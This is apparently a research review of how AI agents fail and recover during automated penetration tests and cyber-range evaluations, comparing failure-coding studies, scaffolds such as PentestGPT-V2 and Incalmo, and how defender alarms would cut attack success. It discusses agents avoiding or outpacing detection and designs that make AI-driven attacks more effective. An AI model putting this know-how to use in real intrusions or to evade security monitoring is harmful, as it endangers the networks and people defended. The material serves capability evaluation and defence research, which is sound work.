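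The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it directly, because the novices had used chatbots and the researchers ran the agents themselves. A novice might give up or misread a problem where a researcher would know to keep going.

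The comparison also combines two changes. The agents had newer models, and they could run commands and read the results themselves. A chatbot user had to pass every error message back to the model, whereas an agent can recover from a malformed command in seconds without human effort. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier recovery rather than better hacking knowledge. Running an August 2025 model as an agent on the same challenges would show how much.

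In the RAND test, the researchers sometimes had to step in when a process hung, meaning it stopped responding without finishing. A hung process is a failed step, so in those cases a person did part of the recovery. Counting such runs as ordinary successes overstates how well the agent recovers on its own. Evaluators should record each intervention, or have the scaffold stop hung processes automatically so that every agent gets the same help.

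One agent also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a real danger for companies that clean up only part of an earlier break-in. It can also distort a test, because an agent that starts from another model's foothold skips the failures that came before it, and its run shows fewer failures than it should. Evaluators can prevent this by resetting the target completely before every run.

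Because agents now solve these challenges easily, Sperisen and colleagues think that tests against passive targets may soon be too easy to be useful. They note that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone leave out. Zero Energy supports part of their argument. It was much harder than a CTF task and better protected than The Last Ones, yet it was solved the first time it was used.

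In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) named poor representation of defensive monitoring as one of the limits of CTF tests, and described ranges that include defensive tools. But tools that only block or record an attack do not replace people who act on what the tools find.

### What a failed step costs under active defence

On an undefended range, a failed step costs time and tokens. A defender adds the risk that it will raise an alarm. Suppose that an attack has n steps, that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and that the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. Each failed attempt has a probability a of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The agent then finishes with probability

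(p / (p + (1 − p)a))ⁿ

The table applies this to a chain of 32 steps, again with assumed figures.

| Each attempt succeeds (p) | No alarms | 1% of failures raise the alarm | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 44% |
| 75% | 100% | 90% | 35% | under 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 73% | 5% | under 0.1% |

All three agents would get a perfect score on an undefended range with a large enough budget. The best agent would fail about twice per run along the way, and the worst about 32 times. If one failure in ten raises the alarm, the best agent still usually succeeds and the worst almost never does. The Astra models' perfect scores on Zero Energy are compatible with any row of this table.

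A defender can also close a route without ending the attack, for example by resetting a stolen password or disconnecting a machine. To recover, the agent has to realise somebody has changed the network and work out which of its other findings still hold. It may also have lost the position it would normally fall back to.

Under these conditions, the best response to a failure may be different. Retrying quickly is often sensible on an undefended range, but against a defender it may raise a second alarm that confirms the first. Waiting may be better, although an agent with a token or time budget has little reason to wait. The experiments that AISI observed could also expose an agent to a defender. An agent can safely test an idea on a copy built on its own machine, but every test on the live network gives a defender another chance to notice it.

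Recovering quickly from failed steps helps an attacker even when none of them raises an alarm, because a shorter run leaves defenders less time to react. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have given a security team 15.4 hours to notice something and respond, while the fastest run would have given it just over five. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any team that responds.

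Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders are expensive and complex to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Human defenders also learn from one run what to look for in the next, so repeated runs against the same team are not independent measurements. A simulated defender, like the one in some AgentCyberRange networks, follows the same rules every time, which makes runs easier to compare. But it may miss activity that a person would find suspicious, or respond so predictably that an agent can work around it.

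An easier first step is to record the alarms that agents would have raised on ranges where nobody responds. An evaluator could mark the first action in each run that a security team would probably have investigated, and report how far the agent had got by then. This would understate what agents can do, because an agent with no reason to avoid detection will not try to. Running the same range again with a penalty for each alarm would show whether agents can make fewer risky attempts and still recover from failed ones.

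## Studies that read the transcripts of failed runs

Task scores and step counts show where a run ended, but finding out what the agent was doing when it got stuck requires reading the transcript. Several groups have done this for failed attacks and sorted the failures into categories. Their studies are the best evidence on what stops agents, but most leave out successful runs, so they cannot show how often agents recover from failed steps.

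### How researchers code a transcript

Researchers code a transcript by giving it one or more labels from a list of categories. They choose which runs to read, then either take the categories from earlier work or build the list from what they find in the transcripts, which is called open coding. Ideally, at least two people label the same runs separately, measure how often they agree, and settle their differences by discussion.

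They need to measure agreement before the discussion, because the discussion removes the disagreements. The usual measure is kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of runs on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each put 58% of runs in one category and 42% in another. They would agree on 51% of runs by chance, so agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of only 0.59.

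*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study of agents looking for flaws in the Linux kernel, used a language model to analyse all the failed runs and draft the categories. Five graduate students then independently labelled a sample to check the categories.

Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI examined agents' activity on its private cyber tasks and warned that its pass rates could understate what a model can do if a bug got in the agent's way. A reviewer who looks only for the agent's mistakes could blame the agent for such a bug.

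### Deng and colleagues' 200 failed runs

Deng and colleagues, whose categories the first section used, did the largest of these studies of penetration testing. They took 40 failed runs from each of five systems, spread across 104 web tasks, 13 single machines and the five-machine Windows network. Two researchers coded the runs independently, then reconciled their labels by discussion. Deng and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed before that discussion.

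The researchers divided the failures into two groups. In a capability gap, the agent describes the right approach but cannot carry it out. In what they call a complexity barrier, the agent has already used its tools successfully but plans badly or loses track of what it knows.

| Group | Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps (42%) | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
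| | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Planning and memory (58%) | Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| | Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| | Exploring without moving on to attack | 12% |
| | Completing stages but failing to link them | 12% |

Committing too early and exploring for too long are opposite mistakes, so telling every agent to give up sooner would help some and harm others. One agent that committed too early stole a scrambled password and made 47 failed attempts to crack it with different word lists and rules. These attempts were still repetition, because the agent never questioned its belief that it had to crack the password, or considered that the format of the scrambled password pointed to a way around the login.

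The overall 42/58 split depends heavily on which tasks the runs came from, and a different mix would have changed it without any change in the agents. Better tools could fix 68% of failures on the web tasks but would leave 79% of those on the Windows network. If the 68% holds for the coded sample, at most 62% of that sample can have come from web tasks, although they make up 85% of all the tasks.

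The 68% also appears to come from judging the failures, not from repairing them. In the experiment from the first section, giving one system the missing tool documentation repaired only about 15% of its failures on the web tasks (its failure rate was 73%, and it fell by 11 percentage points). Better tools could repair more, but this experiment does not show that they would repair 68%.

The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. An agent that used a tool successfully earlier in a run can operate that tool, but may not know enough for the next step. The planning group may therefore include some failures caused by missing knowledge.

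Deng and colleagues argue that the planning failures all occur because agents cannot judge how hard a path will be, and that this is largely true whichever model the agent uses. A newer study of a different kind of security task, *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), suggests that the model matters more than this. It tested agents on finding flaws in the rules of business software, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's order. The most common failure for Claude Opus 4.8 was misunderstanding the software's rules (59.1%). For GPT-5.4 it was investigating in the wrong direction (50.9%), and for Kimi K2.6 it was poor control of the testing process (55.8%). These agents were searching for single flaws, so the percentages may not apply to long attacks, but they are a reason to doubt that all models fail in the same way.

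### Looping, mostly in one system

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested six systems on 14 practice machines and exercises. Three were the models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used directly. The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, were scaffolds that ran on GPT-4 and divided the work among several components. Huang and colleagues attributed 68% of looping to prompts with no explicit stop condition, 22% to components that did not share information, and 10% to a bias towards repeating steps that seem safe.

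The three causes of looping seem to describe mainly one scaffold, AutoAttacker, rather than a general problem. In the same paper's breakdown by system, the figure for getting stuck in a loop is 50% for AutoAttacker and 0% for each of the other five. Huang and colleagues had rebuilt AutoAttacker from its published description, so the original may have had the stop condition that their version lacked.

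The breakdown is more informative than the list of causes. Only one of the four systems that used GPT-4 looped, which is good evidence that the scaffold caused the looping. A coder can see in a transcript that an agent repeated a step, but not that a bias towards safe steps, learned in training, made it do so. The paper does not describe how the researchers assigned the causes.

It is also unclear what total the failure percentages are based on. They add up to 75% for PenHeal and 251% for AutoAttacker. In the other five systems, the most common failure was ignoring the right password-guessing strategy "initially", at 40% to 70%. If some of those agents found the right strategy later, the study counted recoveries as failures.

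People also intervened 49 times to help AutoAttacker and 5 times to help PenHeal across all tasks. The completion rates do not separate this help from the agents' own recoveries.

### MazeRunner's five classes

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied more recent models in *MazeRunner* and, unlike Huang and colleagues, defined each of their categories. They ran three scaffolds on ten practice machines released between February and April 2026, after the models' training data ended. The scaffolds were their own MazeRunner, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT-V2. Each ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 60 runs of up to 20 million tokens each.

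Only four runs gained root access, meaning full control of the machine. Li and colleagues read the other 56 and assigned each run at least one of five labels. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Failure | MazeRunner (17 runs) | Claude Code (20) | PentestGPT-V2 (19) | All (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 5 | 11 | 13 | 29 (52%) |
| Attack code that did not work | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 (38%) |
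| Abandoning the right path too early | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 (21%) |
| Forgetting a clue | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 (18%) |
| Failing to find necessary information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (4%) |

MazeRunner made fewer planning errors but had more trouble with attack code. Li and colleagues suggest that more of its runs reached the stage where the code mattered because it planned better, though they caution that this was not a controlled comparison. Their explanation is plausible, but they classified their own system's failures alongside those of its competitors, and they do not say whether the people doing so knew which system had produced each transcript. The difference in forgotten clues is too small to mean much.

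The 56 runs also contain less information than 56 unrelated failures would. On each of three of the ten machines, all six combinations of scaffold and model finished the same number of subtasks before stopping (7 of 13, 4 of 15 and 2 of 21). If each group of six stopped at the same obstacle, three obstacles account for 18 of the failed runs, almost a third of the sample.

In 15 of the 56 failed runs, the agent gained user-level access to the machine before it got stuck. It had probably got past several failed steps by then, but the labels for these runs record only what went wrong.

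### The three schemes side by side

The next table compares the categories with the four kinds of failed step from the first section. The percentages for Huang and colleagues are ranges across their six systems.

| Kind of failed step | Deng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty action | Missing tool or incorrect syntax, 26% | Syntax errors, 2–15%; misused tools, 5–20% | Attack code that did not work, 38% |
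| Wrong hypothesis | Early commitment, 16% | No clear equivalent | Planning error, 52% |
| Lost information | Forgotten findings, 18% | Lost awareness of earlier findings, 3–18% | Forgotten clues, 18% |
| Changed environment | None | Blocked after too many requests, 0–10% | None |
| Outside the four kinds | Misread output or missing knowledge, 16%; exploring without attacking, 12%; unlinked stages, 12% | Looping, 0–50% | Early abandonment, 21%; information not found, 4% |

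Percentages in the same row are not directly comparable. Deng and colleagues apparently gave each run one label, since their shares add up to 100%, while Li and colleagues could give a run several. The matching 18% for forgetting is therefore partly a coincidence, but forgetting is a real problem in both studies, though not the main one.

Early abandonment is a poor response to a failed step rather than a kind of failed step. The agent leaves the right path after something goes wrong. An agent that commits too early makes the opposite mistake and stays on the wrong path after repeated failures. To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to judge whether a failure is evidence against the whole path or only against one attempt. Measuring how long it persists would not show whether it judged well.

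Changed environments are almost absent from all three schemes. They may be rare on practice machines with no active defender, and they are easy for a coder to miss.

### An older and a newer system on the same machines

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older one used Kimi K2.5, and a person carried out each command it proposed without correcting it or changing its plan. The newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran on its own. Because the model, the scaffold and the degree of automation all differed, the study shows how much better the newer combination is but can't show which differences caused the improvement.

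The older system solved the easiest machine in every run but stalled in all three runs on the other two, after completing 7, 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks. Lovelace and colleagues define a stall as a sustained period with no new finding and no meaningfully different approach. Changing only a username, file path, word list or command option does not count as a different approach.

They then coded the three stalls in detail:

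- In one run, the agent broke into the machine and spent about six cycles on variations of the same method for gaining more rights. It also mistook a written description of a vulnerability for program code.
- In another, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the decoy text inside the file instead. It then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords.
- In the remaining run, it repeated earlier exploration as if it had never done it. It later found the hidden address of a web page, took it for a location in a program's memory, and spent the rest of the run examining the program.

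Fixation, or varying a failed tactic without changing the broader approach, appeared in all three. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly struggled to choose what to do with its findings, because each transcript contained evidence for a way forward that the agent did not use. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their failed runs outside security.

In the run with the hidden address, this conclusion depends on which part of the run is considered. The agent lost track of its earlier work for roughly the first two-thirds of the run. Lovelace and colleagues classified the failure by how the run ended, so they attributed it to the misread address. If they had classified it by what took the most effort, they would have attributed it to memory. With only three stalls from one system, that choice greatly affects the conclusion.

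The newer system succeeded in all 17 admitted runs on the three machines, both with and without an extra record of what it had already explored. The record did not improve outcomes and had little chance to, because the agent never repeated an exploration task with the same objective.

All three machines have published solutions that the model may have seen in training, so a perfect record on them is less impressive than it sounds. Lovelace and colleagues also excluded runs that crashed, ended in refusals, or reached a turn or decision limit while still making progress. This is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but an agent that recovers too slowly to finish within its limits would drop out of the results instead of counting as a failure. The paper does not give the number of excluded runs.

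In three exploratory runs against a longer target, an agent using a newer model, Claude Opus 5, used up its limit of 60 decisions without breaking in. In each run, it divided the work into 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of which explored or tested the same two parts of the target. The final records of two runs contain no attack tasks, and the third contains four, none of which worked. This closely resembles the exploring without attacking that Deng and colleagues found in older systems.

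The amount of repetition measured in these runs depends on how repetition is defined. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, but 20 to 25 times per run it went back to a part it had already examined. Counting only repeated objectives misses the problem, but counting every return may exaggerate it, because the agent had recorded new evidence before each return.

### Why failed runs cannot give a recovery rate

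In every failed run, there was at least one problem that mattered from which the agent did not recover. A study that reads only these runs leaves out those in which the agent recovered from every such problem. It therefore underestimates the recovery rate, and the error can be large.

Suppose 125 runs each contain three obstacles, and the agent's first attempt at each obstacle always fails. The agent recovers from each failure 80% of the time, and the run ends if it doesn't. On average, 25 runs end at the first obstacle, 20 at the second and 16 at the third, which leaves 64 successful runs.

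| Runs studied | Number of runs | Failed steps | Recoveries | Apparent recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs only | 61 | 113 | 52 | 46% |
| Successful runs only | 64 | 192 | 192 | 100% |
| All runs | 125 | 305 | 244 | 80% |

Someone who read every failed run without making a mistake would still conclude that the agent recovers less than half the time, and reading more failed runs would not correct the error. The same calculation gives 48% for an agent that truly recovers 90% of the time and about 50% for one that recovers 99% of the time, so a reader can hardly tell a good agent from an excellent one using failed runs alone.

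Reading only failed runs also distorts how common each type of error appears. If agents usually fix malformed commands within a step or two, most malformed commands occur in runs that go on to succeed or that fail for some other reason. Deng and colleagues' 26% for missing tools and incorrect syntax is a share of failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents make these errors or correct them.

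Some definitions also exclude errors from which the agent recovers. Li and colleagues count a planning error only if the agent strays from the right route "without subsequent recovery", so they would not count one if an agent strayed for fifty commands and then returned.

In one of Lovelace and colleagues' successful runs, the newer system tried one way to gain more privileges, found that it did not work, and then gained full control with a password it had obtained. The failure analysis leaves out this clear recovery from a wrong hypothesis because the run succeeded.

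### What studies of all runs add

To calculate a recovery rate, researchers need to sample runs regardless of outcome, mark every failed step, and record whether the agent then made progress again. None of these penetration-testing studies does all of this, but some do part of it.

In all 60 runs, Li and colleagues counted what they call invalid commands, which include needless repetition, tool errors, and further variations on an attack that has already failed three times. Their counts add up to 4,382 of 13,139 commands, or 33%. In the four runs that gained root access, the share was 20%.

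Runs could therefore succeed despite invalid commands. MazeRunner gained root access on the same machine with both models, using 79 commands with Sonnet 4.5 (7 invalid) and 351 with DeepSeek-V3.2 (80 invalid). A study of only failed runs would have missed how the DeepSeek run got past its invalid commands. But the counts of invalid commands do not show which commands led to a recovery. They also exclude the first three failures of an attack and include serious departures from the known solution, some of which may have been reasonable to try.

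*Reveree* (2026) compared solved and unsolved runs by agents that had to work out how compiled programs function. On one set of CTF tasks, the two groups did about equally well in the early stages. They diverged when agents had to identify the program's algorithm, which happened in 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved runs. Reading only the unsolved runs would not have shown that the early stages made little difference. On an easier set, though, the unsolved runs completed more of the analysis stages than the solved ones, perhaps because an agent could often find the flag without a full analysis.

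*Reveree* also recorded how 852 failed runs ended. Half used up their budget, 19% reached a limit on planning rounds, and in 25% the agent gave up. More than two-thirds ended at a limit set by the evaluator. Some of those agents might still have recovered, so someone coding the transcripts may be wrong to treat their last failed step as final.

*When to Intervene?* (2026), which studied agents outside security, reports that they recovered on average from 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Comparable figures for cyberattacks are missing. A study of failed runs alone would have found only the lower rate, while the overall average lies between the two, depending on how many runs succeeded.

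The same study found that agents completed more tasks when they recovered from every error, but that those that recovered from only some errors did about as badly as those that recovered from none, as one would expect when each step depends on earlier ones. Agents that had recovered from one type of error also tended to recover better from later errors of the same type, but the evidence that this helped with other types was limited. If agents improve in the same way during cyberattacks, their recovery rate would change over the course of a run, and a single average would hide the change.

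*Agent-Diff* (2026) looked at how agents responded to errors in 3,625 runs of office software tasks. Agents broke the task into smaller steps in 86.8% of these runs and retried the same thing in 12.1%. But the analysis left out runs with no visible attempt at recovery, so it cannot show how often agents don't respond to errors at all. It also doesn't measure how often each strategy worked.

Studies that include both recovered and unrecovered runs still need to separate recoveries the agent made alone from those it had help with. For *Wink* (2026), four people labeled both kinds of run by coding agents. Loops were the most common problem in the recovered runs, at 39%. However, these agents had received automatic messages telling them to correct course, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would escape a loop alone.

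Comparisons between successful and failed runs can also mislead if the failed runs come from harder tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by software-engineering agents. Longer runs were more likely to fail overall, but less likely to fail once the analysis controlled for task difficulty. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task avoids this problem.

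## Experiments that change the agent

A transcript can show where an agent got stuck, but rarely what would have helped it continue. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they add or remove a scaffold component while keeping the model, tasks and budget the same. If the agent completes more attacks with a better memory, lost information was probably limiting its performance.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better recovery. In the first section's formula, an agent gets past an obstacle with probability p + (1 − p)r, where p is its chance of success on the first try and r is its recovery rate. If p is 80% and r is 50%, the agent gets past 90% of obstacles. Either better tools that raise p to 90% or a better planner that raises r to 75% would increase that to 95%. To tell which improved, researchers have to look at what the agent did after each failed step.

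An addition that makes no difference is also hard to interpret. If an agent lacks both a tool and a way to keep track of passwords, adding only one may leave it stuck at the same step.

### Adaptive planning and four other additions

Huang and colleagues tested five additions to three scaffolds that ran on GPT-4. The one aimed at recovery, adaptive planning, lets an agent reorder its goals or take another route after a partial failure. The others were a shared memory, structured messages between the scaffold's components, a check that blocks redundant actions, and live monitoring of the network. The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to the share of subtasks completed.

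| Scaffold | Before | Shared memory | Messages | Action check | Adaptive planning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning brought the largest gain for AutoAttacker and PenHeal, but only the fourth-largest for PentestGPT. The AutoAttacker result is plausible because that scaffold often stalled or repeated commands before the addition. The PenHeal result is harder to explain, because its completion rate rose by 20.3 points even though Huang and colleagues rated its planning and error recovery as "high" both before and after the addition.

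A more serious problem is that the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100% in every row. The paper lists a completion rate for each scaffold with each addition on its own, so the gains should come from separate experiments. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that total three times, because the additions overlap. For example, a shared memory and a check on redundant actions should both prevent some of the same repeated work.

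The totals would make sense if the researchers had assigned each unfinished subtask to the one addition that ought to fix it. The identical 5.0-point gain from monitoring also fits this explanation, since all three scaffolds had failed every task that required intercepting live traffic. If so, the figures are a diagnosis of the failures rather than a measurement of what adaptive planning achieved.

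PenHeal with adaptive planning completed 72.4% of subtasks, while GPT-4 without any of these scaffolds completed 72.7%, which makes the gains less impressive. The additions may mostly have repaired problems that the scaffolds had introduced. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because people stepped in 23 times to help GPT-4 and only 5 times to help PenHeal in its original form.

### Estimating when to give up

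Deng and colleagues built a scaffold, PentestGPT-V2, around their theory that agents plan badly because they cannot judge how hard a path will be. The scaffold estimates each path's difficulty from four signals: how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the context window is, and how often attempts on that path have succeeded. When the estimate is high, the agent gathers more information before attacking. If the estimate stays very high after three attempts, the scaffold drops the path, but can reopen it if the agent finds new credentials.

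Deng and colleagues report that difficulty estimates cut planning and memory failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged. The 27% makes sense as a share of the original number of failures. For example, if there were originally 200 failures, planning and memory failures would fall from 116 to 54, capability gaps would stay at 84, and the total would fall by 31%. The 27% cannot be a share of the remaining failures, because capability gaps would then have risen from 42% to 73%.

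That would strongly support the theory, but the paper gives no table or breakdown for the result. It is also slightly surprising that the number of capability gaps did not change, because some agents that get past a planning failure should then run into a missing tool or an attack they don't know how to carry out.

The ablation gives more detail. Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 in a plain terminal and added components one after another.

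| Components | Web tasks solved | Single machines fully controlled | Windows network machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain terminal | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Tools and documentation added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Difficulty estimates and tree search added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

Tools helped most on the short web tasks and made no difference on the Windows network, as the theory predicts. But each addition builds on the previous ones, so the table doesn't show what memory would achieve without difficulty estimates. The estimates were also added together with a tree search, which keeps a structured record of possible paths and chooses among them, so either could have caused the gain.

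In a smaller test that partly separates the two, Deng and colleagues ran the tree search with GPT-4o on 30 practice machines and varied how strongly it avoided paths it rated as difficult.

| Penalty for difficult paths | Backtracking rate | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 68.4% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 73.8% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 69.8% |

Agents did best when they backtracked a moderate amount. The differences are small, so the best setting is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that frequent backtracking is not a reliable sign of good recovery. The rule for dropping paths also involves a trade-off. The strictest version wrongly dropped 8.4% of paths and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones, compared with 1.2% and 6.9 attempts for the most lenient.

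Comparing PentestGPT-V2 with the original PentestGPT on the 13 single machines gives the best behavioural evidence about recovery. The original followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before switching, and the new version for 5.1. Successful switches, which are close to a count of recoveries, rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per machine. This suggests that the new agent escaped more dead ends. But the two systems also differ in their tools and memory, so difficulty estimates may explain only part of the improvement.

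On the machine where the original agent made 47 failed attempts to crack a password, the new agent moved on after repeated failures and found a way around the login. The estimates can help an agent decide when to abandon an approach, but the new agent also needed documentation about the relevant weakness from its knowledge base to find a better one.

On the one machine it failed to control, PentestGPT-V2 found the right service but abandoned it after three attempts to attack it. The service used a custom protocol with no public documentation. Repeated failures and an unpredictable number of remaining steps produce a high difficulty estimate whether a path is hopeless or just unfamiliar, so the rule that had saved the agent from a dead end on another machine made it drop the right path here.

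### Reflection and retries

A scaffold can also make the agent reflect on a failed step before it acts again. A survey by He and colleagues, including Gelei Deng, the lead author of the difficulty study, describes increasingly elaborate ways of doing this. Early text-only agents moved on to the next step whether or not the last one had worked. Later agents retried the same command with a modified prompt, often without finding out why it had failed.

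VulnBot, a scaffold with several cooperating agents, classifies each failure as a tool problem or a strategy problem and responds differently to each, because correcting a command doesn't help if the hypothesis behind it is wrong. A newer system, Red-MIRROR, varies the details of an attack within a turn and takes a majority vote across turns before it moves on.

He and colleagues conclude that performance improves with each level of sophistication. This is plausible, but the systems also differ in their models, tools and tests. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, however, VulnBot solved 56% of the web tasks, only two percentage points more than the same model in a plain terminal.

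The survey also cites a more direct test, in which Happe and colleagues studied agents trying to gain higher privileges on Linux machines. Reflection raised the agents' success rate from 33% to 66%, and full guidance raised it to 83%. Reflection therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full guidance, so the agents could probably have corrected many of their failures with what they already knew. All three figures are close to multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that the test used a small set of tasks.

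Reflection also takes extra model calls. A fair comparison would give the agent without reflection the same number of calls to use for ordinary retries. Otherwise, some of reflection's apparent benefit may come from the extra calls.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) deal with this by holding the amount of compute fixed. They look at five ways an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. Two give the agent more attempts or more turns. The other three change the agent by rewriting its prompt after a failed run, training the model on its own successful runs, or having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

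They raised success on a set of beginner-level CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to the starting level, using the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and a computing budget equal to eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, would be a 40% relative gain. The test set had only 36 tasks, so each task counts for almost three percentage points.

In the prompt-rewriting method, the model reflects between runs by reading the last failed run and adding advice to the prompt for the next one, which begins on a fresh copy of the target. This tests whether an agent can learn from a failure, but not whether it can recover while the effects of that failure remain. Wei and colleagues point out that many real targets can't be reset, because failed attempts may lock an account or get the attacker blocked.

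The researchers also note that agents sometimes get stuck repeating the same command, which extra turns alone are unlikely to fix. They had removed the agent's option to give up, to make it work longer on each task, so their results don't show whether it would have given up at sensible times.

### Tuning and training the model

Some experiments keep the scaffold the same and change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so an agent that sees the same error again may respond in the same way. A higher temperature might help the agent stop repeating itself, but could also lead to more malformed commands.

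In a tuning study presented at AAAI 2026, Shao and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in six steps, along with two other settings, on 50 CTF tasks. According to He and colleagues, the study found that capable models did best at a temperature of about 1 with a token limit of 4,096, while smaller models showed no consistent pattern. These were already the defaults of the scaffold used in the tests, so tuning could do little to improve the capable models' results.

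Small differences between settings in this study could easily be luck, because each score is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and gets the same result every time on the rest. Its score would typically vary by about five percentage points between repeats. If all six temperatures were equally good, the best-scoring one would still look about six points better than it really was. The flag score also doesn't show whether a higher temperature reduced repetition.

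Training can target repetition more directly. He and colleagues describe PrivEx-LLM, a small model trained to gain higher privileges on Linux machines. The training rewarded success, speed and good reconnaissance, and penalised invalid or repeated commands. The model succeeded 95.8% of the time within 20 rounds. Because the training combined five kinds of reward, it is not clear how much the penalty for repetition contributed. The result also covers only one stage of an attack.

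### Preventing failed steps

A scaffold can also reduce the number of failures the agent has to recover from. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system in which the model gives high-level instructions, such as moving to another machine, and ordinary software carries them out. The software also keeps a record of the network, so the model doesn't have to remember everything it has found.

The system's developers, He et al., tested it on 40 simulated networks, many of them with 22 to 50 machines. They report that it succeeded on 37, while the strongest single agent without it succeeded on 3. The 95% intervals for the true success rates are 80–97% and 3–20%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. They also report that separating planning from execution contributed more than using a larger model.

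This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that better tools made no difference on the Windows network. The results probably differ because the two scaffolds take over different amounts of the work. PentestGPT-V2's tool component gives the model documentation and checks its commands, but the model still has to choose them. Incalmo's software handles whole steps of the attack and tracks the network, which reduces both faulty actions and lost information.

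The Incalmo result is therefore strong evidence that models on their own make too many errors in long attacks, but weak evidence about how well they recover. Most of the gain probably comes from a higher p in the formula. The developers also built the test networks, so the software may be unusually well suited to the weaknesses they planted.

### Few runs and self-built systems

Researchers often run each version of an agent only a few times. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, from 2024, tested three cumulative additions to the original PentestGPT on two machines. A study described by He and colleagues repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates of 25% to 85%, depending on the model. At such rates, two or three runs can easily give a misleading estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

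Deng and colleagues ran three trials and usually reported the best. This makes little difference on the 104 web tasks, where PentestGPT-V2 with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% at best and 89% on average, compared with 61% and 59% for the leading older scaffold. It matters more on the five-machine network. If two identical agents each had a 50% chance of taking over a particular machine in one trial, a best-of-three comparison would show one succeeding and the other failing about 22% of the time.

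The full system took the same four machines in all three trials, which is stronger evidence than the single machine that each component seems to add in the ablation. The full system also made 18% more model calls on this network than the older scaffolds, which may explain a little of its advantage.

Developers also have an advantage when they test their own systems. Deng and colleagues tuned PentestGPT-V2 on separate practice machines but ran the older scaffolds with default settings, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from them. They also entered PentestGPT-V2 in a live competition, where it solved 10 of 13 new machines. This is good evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar targets, but it doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, because no other scaffold ran the same model alongside it.

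Tests by other groups have been less favourable. In Li and colleagues' study, PentestGPT-V2 failed all but one of its runs, and most of the failures involved planning errors. They were promoting a competing system, and counting errors in failed runs cannot show how many planning errors the scaffold prevented. Still, their results give no sign that difficulty estimates had largely solved the planning problem on newer machines.

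### Scaffold or model

Deng and colleagues argue that better models alone do not remove planning failures, so scaffolds should supply what models lack. They also argue that most older scaffolds compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Their scores on the web tasks let us compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the scaffold. The GPT-5.2 scores come from runs with extended reasoning.

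| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 53% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 50% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 61% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 56% |
| Plain terminal | Not reported | Not reported | 54% |
| PentestGPT-V2 | Not reported | Not reported | 85% |

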